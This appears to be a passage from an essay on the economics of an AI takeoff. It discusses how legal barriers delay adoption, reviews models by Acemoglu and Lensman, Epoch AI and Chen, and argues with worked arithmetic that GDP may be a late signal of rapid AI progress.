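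The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year. It argues that growth that overcame regulation would imply "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change". Ordinary procedures would certainly have trouble keeping up. If a factory took five years to get permission, an economy growing 30% a year would be 3.7 times as large by the time the factory could open. But a government could start with special zones or a faster permit system, which would be a much smaller change than the reply suggests.

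Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast society should adopt a powerful technology, not how fast it will. In their model, the technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that adopt it won't be able to stop using it. Waiting is useful because the longer nothing goes wrong, the safer the technology seems.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average if it comes, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology makes output grow 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it makes output grow 3.8%. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its power, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous future gains. The abstract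 of the 2024 published version limits this result to cases where the damage is large, and Acemoglu and Lensman call the result paradoxical.

Their argument would reverse the rising hazard rate, because a government that followed it would become slower to relax its rules as AI improved faster. But the model only works if growth stays below its 4% discount rate, so it can't be used to decide what to do about growth of 30%. It also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If doctors discover an AI's mistakes mainly by working with it, a ban delays that knowledge too.

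### Legal delay in current models

Few economic models of AI include a legal barrier that can be lifted. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, includes the costs of adjusting investment but omits rules that restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges, which future versions may add. Users can therefore see how computing power and investment affect growth, but not what would happen if the law kept AI out of courtrooms for ten years.

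Other models treat the law as a fixed limit on what AI can do. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tests whether rapid AI adoption could cause an economic crisis. In the middle case, AI can eventually do 60% of tasks, and firms automate 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. The limit is 60% partly because the law requires human involvement in some tasks, and partly because others need physical skill, creativity or social judgement. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) similarly limits how autonomous AI can become, partly because of regulation. These limits never rise, so the models assume that every legal barrier will last, as New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has.

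The exception is a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. It bars the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a date the planner picks in advance, and lets the others choose freely. No crisis or rival can change when this legal delay ends.

A modeller could add uncertain delays fairly easily. If a share *a* of tasks is open to AI now and a share *b* is behind legal barriers with hazard rate *h*, the share that is open after *t* years is on average

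*a* + *b*(1 − e^(−*ht*))

If 70% of tasks are open at first and barriers to the rest fall at a rate of 0.5 a year, an average of 89% would be open after two years. But the modeller should simulate many possible outcomes instead of using only this average. Suppose the reserved share could end up at 5% or 25%, with equal probability. At the average share of 15%, output could grow 6.7-fold if nothing can replace reserved work and any person may do it. The two possible shares allow 20-fold and fourfold growth, which average 12-fold.

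### Why GDP could be a late warning

A legal lag delays AI's effects on output across the economy more than it delays AI research, which needs few permissions. It can still slow research indirectly. Hospitals that are barred from using AI don't pay for it, so developers have less to spend on chips. Slow permits can also hold up new data centres.

The loss of revenue might not matter much. Besiroglu said in 2023 that the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. If legal barriers cut a company's spending on computing by 30% and that growth otherwise continued, the company would fall behind by

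6 × log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 3 months

A fast takeoff could therefore be well under way in the laboratories while GDP grows normally. Clancy gives another reason GDP might not reflect a takeoff, which is that the products of industries where nothing holds AI back may become so cheap that people spend only a small share of their income on them. Further progress in those industries then adds little to GDP. Binder doesn't use GDP at all, because prices would change too much for it to be meaningful.

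Import AI describes research that found American AI computing capacity growing by more than 200% a year, while conventional statistics showed a slowly growing sector. After adjusting for better software, the researchers estimated that AI output grew by about 2,290% in 2024. The adjustment relies on the falling price of a fixed benchmark score, so it has the same weakness as time horizons, and the estimate doesn't mean that users got 24 times as much value.

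GDP growth also doesn't show who benefits. Chen calls the gap between growth in output and growth in total wages "Ghost GDP". Chen expects that firms might stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which is hard to see in official figures. Licensing laws would hide the change for longer in medicine and law, because doctors and lawyers would keep their jobs and incomes.

Rapid GDP growth would be strong evidence of a takeoff, but normal growth is weak evidence against one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a takeoff has begun. Without a takeoff, it would see normal GDP growth 98% of the time. If AI spread freely, it might see normal growth in only 30% of takeoffs, and a normal figure would lower its estimate to

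(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 7%

If legal barriers meant that 80% of takeoffs started with normal growth, a normal growth figure would only lower the government's estimate of the chance that a takeoff had begun to 17%. The government would learn more from AI laboratories, for example from how much of their research AI does and how quickly each model improves on the last.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policies designed for rapid deployment may come too early, while those that assume slow adoption may not be enough. A government can partly avoid choosing between the two by tying different policies to different signals. It could base unemployment support on wages and hiring, which change when AI reaches ordinary workplaces, and base security rules for laboratories on what their models can do.
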